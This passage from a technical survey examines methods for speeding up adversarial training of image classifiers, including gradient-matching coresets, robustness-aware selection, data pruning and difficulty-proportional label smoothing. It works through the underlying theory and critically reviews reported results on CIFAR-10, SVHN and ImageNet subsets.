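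Unlike the gradient alignment rule for minibatches, a coreset has to cover directions that differ from the average, because only the weighted total counts.

Finding the best subset is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast exact method. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore borrow two greedy solvers from ordinary training, both of which add one item at a time:

- *CRAIG* (2020) matches every training picture to the chosen picture with the most similar gradient. It keeps adding the picture that most reduces the total distance between matched gradients. Each chosen picture's weight is the number of pictures matched to it. The total distance is an upper bound on Γ, so CRAIG reduces the error only indirectly.
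- *GradMatch* (2021) works on Γ itself. It picks the picture whose gradient overlaps most with the part of the full gradient not yet matched, refits all the weights, and repeats.

In the toy case both solvers find the exact answer. GradMatch might start with a (1, 0) picture and give it a weight of 2, which leaves (0, 2) unmatched. It then picks a (0, 1) picture, also with a weight of 2. (This ignores a small penalty that GradMatch puts on large weights.)

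### Why the whole set must be attacked first

Computing Γ requires the gradient of each picture's worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, this is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input, so the program can find that input, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual.

An example with one weight shows why this works. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the network's only weight and δ is the attacker's change, anywhere between −5 and 5. At θ = 3, the attacker does best with δ = 3. With δ fixed there, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is 3. Differentiating the worst-case loss gives the same answer, since near θ = 3 that loss is θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 3 is 3. The two gradients match because, although a small change in θ would shift the attacker's best δ slightly, a small shift near a maximum makes almost no difference to the loss.

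With no attack (δ = 0), the gradient in this example is 0 instead of 3. Clean gradients can therefore differ greatly from adversarial ones, and a solver that used them would match the wrong total. The program also can't attack only the pictures it will keep, because it chooses them by comparing all the gradients. So it has to attack the whole training set before each selection.

The theorem gives a single gradient only if one worst input exists, and PGD just approximates that input, as it does in training. For TRADES, the same argument applies to the penalty on attacked outputs, and the program adds the gradient of the clean loss.

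### The algorithm

A training run goes through these steps:

1. Train on the whole dataset with full attacks for a warm-up period.
2. Attack every training picture using the current weights.
3. Compute the loss gradient at each attacked picture.
4. Run CRAIG or GradMatch to choose the subset and its weights.
5. Train on the subset alone for several epochs, with new attacks in every minibatch and each loss multiplied by its weight.
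6. Go back to step 2.

Dolatabadi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for selection in two ways. They compute gradients only for the network's last layer, which takes about as much computation as a forward pass. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, that layer holds about 5,000 of the 11 million weights. They also select small batches of images instead of individual images, so the solver has far fewer items to compare.

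Both shortcuts make the subset's gradient a less accurate match for the full training set's. A subset can closely match the gradient for the last layer and still update the earlier layers in a different direction. However, in the reported tests on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, the versions with batch selection and a warm-up had the best balance of speed and accuracy.

### The convergence bound

The longer paper proves that training on coresets comes close to the lowest possible adversarial loss if the gradient approximation error stays small. After T steps of gradient descent,

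$$L_{\text{best}}-L(\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt T}+\Delta\,\Gamma_{\text{avg}}$$

The left side is the gap between L_best, the lowest adversarial loss reached during training, and the loss at the optimal weights θ*. On the right, Δ is the largest distance between the weights and θ* during training, σ is an upper bound on how steeply any picture's loss changes with the weights, and Γ_avg is the gradient approximation error at each step, Γₜ, averaged over all T steps. The result requires a loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights and a learning rate of Δ/(σ√T).

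Because the loss is convex, the excess loss at step t is at most the inner product of the full gradient and the displacement θₜ − θ*. The proof splits the full gradient into the coreset's gradient and an error. The coreset's gradient gives the first term, which is the usual bound for gradient descent. The error contributes at most Γₜ times Δ at each step, and averaging over all steps gives the second term.

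Only the first term shrinks with longer training. With Δ = 10 and σ = 1, it falls from 1 after 100 steps to 0.1 after 10,000. If the average error is 0.05, the second term stays at 0.5. After step 400, the second term is the larger of the two, and only a better subset can reduce it.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a second bound for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate. The bound's first term shrinks as 1/T. The bound also weights the error at step t in proportion to t, so an error near the end of training counts about twice as much as the average one.

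The bounds leave a lot open for deep networks:

- The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so neither theorem applies directly.
- The theorems concern full gradient descent, while the experiments use minibatches.
- The solver reduces Γ only at the moment of selection. The network then makes thousands of updates on the same subset, and nothing in the proof keeps the error small as the weights move.
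- A low training loss does not guarantee robust accuracy on test pictures, as robust overfitting demonstrates.

The proof also assumes that every error points in the worst possible direction. A random subset redrawn at each step has a large Γ, but its errors point in different directions and mostly cancel, which is why ordinary minibatch training works. The bound therefore makes frequently redrawn random subsets look worse than they are. It can't show that a coreset beats them, so that evidence has to come from experiments.

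### The cost of a whole run

For TRADES on CIFAR-10, Dolatabadi and colleagues keep half the images and reselect them every 20 epochs, using ten attack steps in both training and selection. By the pass count, training on half the data takes 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 passes per example in each epoch. Each selection takes ten attack passes plus about a third of a pass for the last-layer gradients, which adds 0.52 passes per epoch when spread over 20 epochs. The total is 6.0 passes instead of 11, so the coreset phase is 1.8 times as fast as full adversarial training.

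For PGD training on CIFAR-10, selection uses a single-step attack, so it adds only 0.07 passes per epoch, and the speed-up is 2.0. On SVHN, with 30% of the data kept and a ten-step attack during selection, the speed-up is 2.9.

The warm-up should lower these figures. For TRADES, the paper lists 30 warm-up epochs out of 100. If all 30 used the whole dataset, the speed-up would be only 1.5, but the measured speed-up is 1.9. The published pseudocode may explain the difference. It multiplies the warm-up length by the subset size, which leaves 15 epochs on the full data, and it does not select a coreset until epoch 30. If the program skips the 15 epochs in between, it does half the training work of a full run, and the predicted speed-up is again about 1.9. The same explanation fits the measured times for PGD on CIFAR-10 and for SVHN. If so, the coreset runs had fewer epochs than the runs they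 are compared with, which matters because of robust overfitting.

### Results with PGD and TRADES

The table shows the results with GradMatch. Each arrow goes from the result for full adversarial training to the result for the coreset. ImageNet-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes, and the wide ResNet is a much larger network than the 18-layer one.

| Network, loss and dataset | Subset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes | Speed-up |
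|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 85.4 → 83.1% | 44.2 → 41.5% | 344 → 179 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ PGD, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 83.1 → 80.7% | 41.4 → 45.2% | 293 → 148 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 PGD, SVHN | 30% | 95.3 → 95.6% | 53.0 → 50.4% | 389 → 126 | 3.1 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 86.8 → 84.5% | 45.1 → 47.8% | 2,060 → 1,032 | 2.0 |
| Wide ResNet, ℓ∞ PGD, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 86.3 → 83.5% | 45.5 → 42.2% | 2,713 → 1,364 | 2.0 |
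| Wide ResNet, ℓ2 PGD, SVHN | 30% | 95.8 → 96.1% | 45.3 → 45.5% | 2,714 → 874 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, TRADES, ImageNet-100 | 50% | 59.9 → 56.5% | 23.7 → 21.9% | 2,366 → 1,360 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-34, ℓ∞ PGD, ImageNet-100 | 50% | 67.1 → 65.2% | 40.5 → 40.7% | 855 → 404 | 2.1 |

The results mostly support the claimed speed-up of two to three times. Clean accuracy fell by about two to three points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 and rose slightly on SVHN. Changes in robust accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 3.8. CRAIG gave similar results in most comparisons, but with the wide ResNet and TRADES its robust accuracy was four points lower than GradMatch's. All these tests measured robust accuracy using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts rather than AutoAttack.

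A subset that only imitates the full gradient should not improve on full training by 3.8 points. Robust overfitting in the full runs is the likeliest explanation, and a further experiment with the wide ResNet supports it. Dolatabadi and colleagues halved the number of epochs, along with the learning-rate schedule, and trained again with ℓ∞ PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
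|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 120 | 86.3% | 45.5% | 2,713 |
| Coreset | 120 | 83.5% | 42.2% | 1,364 |
| Whole set | 60 | 86.8% | 48.9% | 1,024 |
| Coreset | 60 | 84.3% | 49.0% | 523 |

Training on the whole set for half as many epochs beat the full-length coreset run by nearly seven points of robust accuracy and three of clean accuracy. It also took less time, probably because the shorter runs used a faster machine. Half of the original run's 2,713 minutes would be 1,357, which only equals the coreset's time. Halving the epochs would therefore have been a better way to halve the original run's training time than using the coreset.

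At 60 epochs, the coreset halved the time again without reducing robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. A fair comparison would be 30 epochs on the whole set, which Dolatabadi and colleagues do not report. Coresets look better on SVHN, where the 60-epoch coreset run reached 47.9% robust accuracy in 394 minutes, compared with 47.7% in 1,431 minutes for the whole set.

Selecting a new coreset more often raised robust accuracy slightly but reduced the speed-up. In the 60-epoch CIFAR-10 setting, selecting every ten epochs gave about 49% robust accuracy and a speed-up of nearly 2.0, while selecting every epoch gave about 50% and a speed-up of about 1.8. Selecting every epoch was practical only because the selection attack had a single step.

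They also tried putting the unselected pictures back into training unperturbed, so that only part of the training data was attacked. For the 18-layer ResNet with GradMatch, clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.3% and robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 40.1%, as expected from the mixed objective. Training took only five minutes longer.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Coreset selection does not depend on how the attack measures a change to the picture. Perceptual adversarial training limits the attack by LPIPS distance instead of ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. LPIPS compares the internal values that two pictures produce in a pretrained image network. The goal is robustness to many kinds of change, so the tests include attacks not used in training, such as recolouring a picture or slightly shifting its pixels.

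With 40% of CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet, CRAIG cut training time from 1,683 to 767 minutes. Clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.2%, and average accuracy under the unseen attacks fell from 48.0% to 46.6%. With half of a 12-class ImageNet subset, CRAIG cut training time from 5,613 to 2,817 minutes. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.0%, but average accuracy under the unseen attacks stayed at about 53%.

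That average stayed steady even though accuracy changed substantially under individual attacks. Accuracy fell by about six points under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget but rose by more than 16 under the pixel-shifting attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack, with the usual budget of 8/255, fell from 38.0% to about 34%. The averages therefore understate the losses under standard attacks.

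### A selection rule that needs no labels

Dolatabadi and colleagues' version of gradient matching needs labelled pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, proposed a selection rule for unlabelled ones. Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give the copies similar outputs and different pictures different outputs. The adversarial version also perturbs both copies to make this task harder. Running 1,000 epochs of it on CIFAR-10 took 42.8 hours.

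Their method, *robustness-aware coreset selection* (RCS), starts from a measure called representational divergence:

$$r(x;\theta)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,h_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here h is the network's output and d is a distance between outputs, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small value means that no permitted change can move the output far. RCS looks for the subset S that would most reduce this divergence on a small unlabelled validation set U after one gradient step:

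$$S^*=\arg\min_{S}\sum_{u\in U} r\big(u;\;\theta-\eta\nabla L(S;\theta)\big)$$

where L is the training loss on the subset, η is a step size and the size of S is fixed in advance.

RCS computes a training gradient for every minibatch and the gradient of the divergence on the validation set. It picks the minibatch whose gradient has the largest dot product with the validation gradient, takes a trial step on a copy of the network, and recomputes the validation gradient before the next pick. In the toy case, a validation gradient of (3, 1) gives the (1, 0) pictures a score of 3 and the (0, 1) pictures a score of 1, so RCS picks a (1, 0) picture. If the trial step changes the validation gradient to (0.5, 1), RCS picks a (0, 1) picture next. RCS therefore selects pictures to improve robustness rather than to match the full gradient, and it doesn't weight them individually.

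Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the greedy search, but it is too loose to be very useful. Even under the most favourable constants, it allows the total divergence on the validation set to exceed the best possible total by roughly a third of the number of selected pictures. With 10,000 selected pictures, the allowed excess is more than 3,000, spread over a validation set much smaller than the training set.

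To test the method, they froze each network after contrastive training on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear classifier on top with clean labelled images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Pictures used after the warm-up | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.8 | 78.9% | 39.2% |
| 20%, RCS | 13.0 | 76.0% | 37.2% |
| 20%, random | 11.8 | 72.0% | 29.9% |
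| 5%, RCS | 7.6 | 72.6% | 32.5% |
| 5%, random | 6.5 | 67.5% | 23.0% |

Training on a 20% subset chosen by RCS was 3.3 times as fast as training on the whole set and lowered robust accuracy by two points, while a random subset of the same size lowered it by more than nine. Extending the warm-up on the whole set from 100 to 300 epochs closed the gap between RCS and full-set training, with RCS reaching 39.0% robust accuracy in 19.6 hours.

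Xu and colleagues estimated that adversarial contrastive learning on all of ImageNet, at 32 × 32 pixels, would take 650 hours on four GPUs. They trained only on 5% subsets, which took 112 hours, so they have no full run for comparison. For ordinary adversarial training with labels on the same images, they ran both, and training took 342 hours on the full dataset and 122 hours with RCS on 20% of it. After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 59.7% for full training, 58.1% for RCS and 56.5% for random subsets. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the accuracies were much further apart, at 50.9%, 46.9% and 39.6%. Careful selection seems to matter less if the whole network is trained again afterwards.

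### How much better than random?

Dolatabadi and colleagues compare coresets with random subsets only in a plot for TRADES, where GradMatch had lower robust error at every subset size. Xu and colleagues give numerical results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with ten-step PGD. They used the whole training set for the first 30 epochs and tested with 20-step PGD. "Gradient matching" refers to Dolatabadi and colleagues' method, run from its public code.

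| Pictures used after the warm-up | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 314 | 82.5% | 52.1% |
| 20%, gradient matching | 172 | 80.7% | 50.8% |
| 20%, RCS | 131 | 81.9% | 50.9% |
| 20%, random | 119 | 76.9% | 35.7% |
| 5%, gradient matching | 142 | 78.4% | 49.3% |
| 5%, RCS | 106 | 78.8% | 49.5% |
| 5%, random | 92 | 69.5% | 32.7% |

Gradient matching and RCS produce about equally robust models, but RCS is faster. With a 5% subset, gradient matching took 50 minutes longer than random selection, while RCS took 14 minutes longer, partly because it uses only three attack steps during selection.

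The gap between selected and random subsets is surprisingly large. Both selection rules choose whole batches of pictures, and if the program shuffles the data first, each batch is a random sample. A fifth of those batches should look much like a random fifth of the data, yet robust accuracy differs by 15 points. Doubling the random subset from 10% to 20% of the data also raised its robust accuracy by only 0.3 points. One possible cause is that the baseline kept using one random subset while the selected subsets kept changing, which would have let the network overfit to the same few pictures. But Xu and colleagues describe the baseline as random choice in place of the selection step, which implies a new draw each time, so the gap needs an independent check. With TRADES and 20% of the data, the gap was about half as large, with robust accuracy of 44.1% for random choice and 51.5% for gradient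 matching.

The comparison with full training is better supported for single-step attacks, because two groups ran it. Dolatabadi and colleagues used coresets of half the data in FGSM training with a random start, which cut training time from 31.1 to 16.4 minutes. Clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 82.5%, while robust accuracy under PGD stayed at about 48%. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison using AutoAttack to measure robustness. Robust accuracy was 41.0% with the whole set and 40.9% with gradient matching, and clean accuracy again fell by more than three points. Attacking only half the images but training on all of them could have made single-step training at most 1.3 times as fast, whereas dropping half the images nearly doubled its speed.

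The results with 5% of the data depend heavily on the warm-up. The warm-up's 30 epochs on the whole set take about 79 minutes at the speed of the full run, which is three quarters of the total time for RCS. The warm-up also ends just as the learning rate first drops, when robust accuracy often jumps in full adversarial training. Training on the whole set for about 40 epochs, with a shortened schedule, would take as long as the RCS run. Until someone runs that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 49% robust accuracy comes from the coreset and how much from the warm-up.

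## What happens when examples are left out of training altogether?

Coreset methods weight the images they keep to compensate for those they drop. Simpler pruning methods drop some images without reweighting the rest. Either way, the network trains on less data, which may hurt adversarial training more than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues made the claim in the title of their 2018 paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* cites that paper and later work in which extra data helped adversarial training more than ordinary training.

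### Why robustness can take more data

To see how this can happen, suppose each picture has 3,072 values. Each value averages 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A simple learner multiplies each training picture by its label, averages the results, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight should equal 1, but with n training pictures it is typically off by about 5/√n.

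On an unperturbed test picture, these errors point in random directions and mostly cancel across the 3,072 values. If an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 0.5, the best attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. The errors make the weights larger on average, so their effects add up under attack.

| Training pictures (n) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
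|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 98% | about 1% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | about 38% |
| 9 | nearly 100% | about 89% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With one training picture, the weights have an average size of about 4.1, so the attack removes about 2 per value while the class signal contributes only 1. With 25 pictures, the average size is 1.2, and the signal contributes more than the attack removes. The gap between the number of pictures needed for clean accuracy and the number needed for robust accuracy also grows with picture size. If each picture had four times as many values and the noise variance doubled, one training picture would still give the same clean accuracy, but the number needed for 50% robust accuracy would double.

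In this case every training picture is equally informative. Real pictures are not, so the effect of pruning may depend on which ones go.

### Dropping pictures at random or by loss

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) permanently discarded part of the training set at the third epoch. They trained with FGSM from a random start, without early stopping, and tested with AutoAttack. Each row below averages 30 runs on CIFAR-10.

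| Pictures removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 44.6% | 30.2 |
| 20%, random | 73.3% | 39.6% | 25.6 |
| 60%, random | 64.0% | 33.5% | 16.0 |
| 20%, by loss | 70.7% | 37.8% | 26.4 |
| 60%, by loss | 50.6% | 25.3% | 16.6 |

The paper reports that leaving out a random 40% of the pictures reduced running time by 30%. It gives the loss of robust accuracy as 7% in the introduction and 8% in the abstract. These must be percentage points, because the losses from leaving out 20% and 60% are 5 and 11 points. Leaving out 40% removed about a sixth of the robust accuracy. Keeping only a fifth of the data made training three times as fast and lowered robust accuracy by 14 points.

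Pruning by loss was worse than pruning at random. According to the text, the rule in the table removes equal numbers of the lowest-loss and highest-loss pictures, but the published pseudocode drops the pictures whose loss is closest to the average. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed only low-loss pictures, both clean and robust accuracy fell very steeply. Removing only high-loss pictures gave slightly worse results than random removal and hurt clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

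They explain the difference with a toy model in which each picture has one robust feature, equal to +1 or −1, and many fragile features that an attacker can reverse. The robust feature matches the label more reliably in some pictures than in others, for example 90% of the time in half the pictures and 60% of the time in the other half. A classifier that relies on this feature has a high loss wherever it disagrees with the label. Dropping those pictures removes 10% of the reliable half and 40% of the other, so the reliable pictures' share rises from 50% to 60%. Dropping low-loss pictures lowers the share instead. The argument assumes the network already relies on robust features, but three epochs is early for that.

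On MNIST, robust accuracy was 70.05% with the full training set and 70.11% after 60% of the examples were dropped based on their loss. They report this as a gain in robustness, but the standard deviation between runs was above 7 points in both cases. Even with 30 runs each, the difference has an uncertainty of about 2 points, so a gain of 0.06 points is too small to show an improvement. The experiment does support the claim that MNIST has more images than robust accuracy requires, though average clean accuracy fell by 3 points.

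### Choosing what to keep

Random pruning beat the loss-based rule on CIFAR-10, so Li and colleagues looked for a better one. They used a multi-step attack and chose a new subset every 20 epochs. Besides gradient matching, they adapted GLISTER, which sets aside a tenth of the training data for validation and looks for the subset that would train the network to do best on attacked validation images.

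| Loss and dataset | Kept | Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 30% | GLISTER | 82.7 → 77.6% | 49.1 → 41.6% | 3.45 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 30% | Gradient matching | 82.7 → 75.7% | 49.1 → 42.2% | 3.01 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 30% | GLISTER | 81.0 → 72.0% | 46.9 → 39.9% | 3.44 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 30% | Gradient matching | 81.0 → 73.7% | 46.9 → 41.0% | 3.09 |
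| TRADES, CIFAR-100 | 50% | GLISTER | 55.9 → 51.3% | 23.4 → 20.6% | 1.91 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-100 | 50% | Gradient matching | 55.9 → 51.0% | 23.4 → 20.4% | 1.88 |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 50% | GLISTER | 54.9 → 46.4% | 22.7 → 19.8% | 2.02 |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 50% | Gradient matching | 54.9 → 48.1% | 22.7 → 21.2% | 2.00 |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 6 to 7.5 points lower with pruning in all four comparisons, although the abstract describes the accuracy of the pruned runs as "similar or superior". With MART and gradient matching on CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose by a point at the usual budget, but AutoAttack accuracy fell.

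Longer training recovers some of the lost robustness. With TRADES and gradient matching, doubling training from 100 to 200 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 43.6%. The 200-epoch run on the subset takes roughly 70% as long as 100 epochs on the whole dataset, which reached 49.1%. Choosing the subset more often also helps a little. Over 200 epochs, nine selections gave 43.6%, compared with 43.0% for four.

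Li and colleagues also combined pruning with BulletTrain's varying attack lengths, which sped up training by a factor of 5.66 on CIFAR-10 and 3.67 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.8% and about 20%, respectively, so the shorter attacks added little to the loss from pruning. They report no results for random subsets, so it is unclear how much the selection rules contributed.

*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* keeps every picture in training but perturbs only the easily attacked ones. Robustness on ImageNet fell slightly, from 83.5% to 81.8% when any of the network's top five guesses counts as correct. Because the network still trained on the unperturbed pictures, this result does not show that it can do without them.

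### Removing the hardest pictures

In the studies so far, training is faster but the network loses some robustness. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee and colleagues argue that training on some pictures makes the network less robust, so dropping them is beneficial apart from any gain in speed. They measure a picture's difficulty by how often the network mislabels it during training. They train a wide ResNet with a ten-step attack at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and test it with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which is designed to be reliable and efficient.

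| CIFAR-10 pictures removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest fifth lowered robust accuracy and left clean accuracy unchanged.

The contrast is much sharper when networks train on only one of these groups. Lee and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 10,000 images, using ordinary training and adversarial training with three attack budgets. Under ordinary training, the two groups were almost equally useful.

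| Training | 10,000 easiest: clean | 10,000 easiest: robust | 10,000 hardest: clean | 10,000 hardest: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5% | – | 77.6% | – |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 75.7% | 62.0% | 45.5% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 69.7% | 51.5% | 32.2% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 61.6% | 39.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

At 8/255, the network trained on hard pictures did worse under attack than guessing among ten classes would.

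Part of the reason is that attacks make hard pictures even harder. Take a linear classifier that gives the correct class a probability of σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the picture's distance from the decision boundary. The size of the picture's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − σ(z), and an attack reduces z by ε. Before an attack, 1 − σ(z) is 0.27 for a hard picture at distance 1 and 0.02 for an easy one at distance 4. An attack with ε = 1 raises these values to 0.50 and 0.05, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap in gradient size always grows if both pictures are on the correct side, their inputs have similar length, and ε is below the average of the two distances. In trained networks, they found that the average size of the prediction error rose sharply with the attack budget on hard pictures and only slightly on easy ones.

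### The memorisation model

Their explanation is that adversarial training can fit hard pictures only by memorising them. In the model behind this explanation, each picture has a label y of +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature. The table gives the average value of each kind of feature.

| Feature | Normal picture | Hard picture in training | New hard picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | ηy | 0 | 0 |
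| Fragile features (d of them) | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation feature | 0 | ηy | βηy |

Every nonzero entry also has noise with variance 1. The budget ε lies between βη and η, so an attacker can reverse a fragile feature's average but not a robust one's. The memorisation feature represents whatever identifies an individual training picture. It looks robust during training because it reliably indicates the right label, but it is fragile on pictures the network has not trained on.

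Adversarial training of a linear classifier on m normal and n hard pictures sets the weights of the fragile features to zero and the other two to

$$w_{\text{robust}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

Hard pictures therefore draw weight away from the robust feature. From this, Lee and colleagues derive two theorems about what happens as the number of hard pictures, n, grows. On new normal pictures, clean and robust accuracy both fall. On new hard pictures, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls. By a further approximation, overall clean accuracy rises with n as long as n³ ≤ βm³, where m is the number of normal pictures. With β = 0.25 and 40,000 normal pictures, that holds for up to about 25,000 hard ones. The theorems thus predict the measured result that removing hard pictures lowers clean accuracy and increases robustness.

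The proofs are weaker than they look, because they assume that the classifier has a fixed offset b that is not zero. Clean accuracy on normal pictures is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\eta+\frac{b}{w_{\text{robust}}}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\eta-\frac{b}{w_{\text{robust}}}\Big)\Big]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Robust accuracy has the same form with η − ε in place of η. If b = 0, both reduce to a constant, and adding hard pictures changes nothing for normal ones. The two classes are mirror images and equally common, so nothing in the model pushes b away from zero. Even with an offset the effect can be tiny. For η = 2, ε = 1 and b = 0.5, adding 10,000 hard pictures to 40,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal pictures from 81.2% to 81.1%.

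The experiments are better evidence. Lee and colleagues trained one network with the 5,000 hardest pictures and another without them. Robust accuracy on those pictures reached 100% in the first network and stayed at 0% in the second. Easy pictures kept substantial robust accuracy even when the network had not trained on them. The 0% figure partly reflects how they chose the hard pictures. If a network keeps mislabelling pictures during training, a network that never trained on them is unlikely to classify them correctly under attack. That selection does not account for the 100% figure, which is hard to explain without memorisation.

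Another test replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest pictures with random ones. Clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.3%, but robust accuracy fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%. Correct labels on hard pictures seem to contribute a lot to clean accuracy and almost nothing to robustness. Leaving the same pictures out of training raised robust accuracy to 48.8%.

### Softening labels instead of pruning

When Lee and colleagues removed pictures from CIFAR-10, starting with the hardest, robust accuracy rose until about 20% were gone and then declined. The turning point also changed with the budget. In the model, hard and normal pictures are separate groups, but real difficulty is a matter of degree, and a larger cut removes pictures with usable robust features. Finding the right cut-off requires a new search for each dataset and budget.

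Their alternative keeps every picture and changes its label. *Label smoothing* replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a lower figure λ and shares out the remainder among the other classes, which discourages the network from memorising the label with full confidence. Difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS) smooths hard pictures more:

$$\lambda_i = 1-(1-\lambda)\,S_i$$

Here Sᵢ is the picture's difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the figure for the hardest picture. With λ = 0.5, the setting for CIFAR-10, the hardest picture's label gives the correct class 50% and each of the nine others about 5.6%. The label for a picture with a difficulty of 0.2 gives the correct class 90%.

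The next table shows robust accuracy under the A³ attack for training on all images, training on all but the hardest tenth, and training with DPLS. The perturbation budget is 8/255 unless stated otherwise. STL-10 is a small dataset with 5,000 training images in ten classes.

| Dataset | PGD: all | PGD: pruned | PGD: DPLS | TRADES: all | TRADES: pruned | TRADES: DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
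| CIFAR-10 | 51.8% | 52.6% | 54.0% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0% | 82.7% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 83.7% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 28.1% | 29.3% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| SVHN | 35.2% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| STL-10 | 33.1% | 33.2% | 34.8% | 33.2% | 34.9% | 36.1% |

DPLS beat pruning in every row of the results table, and on CIFAR-10 with PGD it left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.1%. Smoothing all CIFAR-10 labels equally, by about the same average amount, gave only 52.0%, so it matters that DPLS targets the hard images. According to the supporting theorem, the best λ for each image is proportional to the strength of its robust feature, but this does not follow from the proof. The proof minimises a linear function over a range of allowed values, and the minimum of such a function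 is at an end of the range. The theory therefore supports either full smoothing or none, and the support for graded smoothing comes from the experiments.

Neither method saves much time the way Lee and colleagues used it. DPLS still attacks every picture. The pruning runs used the whole dataset for the first 90 of 110 epochs, so removing a fifth of it for the last 20 saves less than 4% of the computation.

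Most of the gains from pruning are small, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. Pruning the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points under the stronger attack, but slightly lowered it under ordinary PGD, from 56.4% to 56.2%. The stronger attack is the better guide, but the gain needs to be confirmed by repeating the experiment.

### Keeping only the easy pictures

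Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, go further and train only on easy pictures from the beginning. They define hardness as the length of the loss gradient with respect to the picture, averaged over the epochs of an ordinary training run:

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta_i,x,y)\rVert_2$$

where θᵢ are the weights after epoch i and N is the number of epochs. A large value means that a small change to the picture moves the loss a lot, which is what an attacker looks for. Their method, EasyCore, keeps the pictures with the lowest averages. One ordinary run supplies the ranking, and they reuse it for other networks because the scores agree well between architectures.

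They used TRADES and an 18-layer ResNet to compare EasyCore with random subsets and with a version of Dolatabadi and colleagues' coresets that skips the warm-up on all the data. The figures are robust accuracies under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Dataset | Kept | Easiest | Random | Coreset, chosen once | Coreset, reselected every 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 30.7% |
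| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 11.9% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
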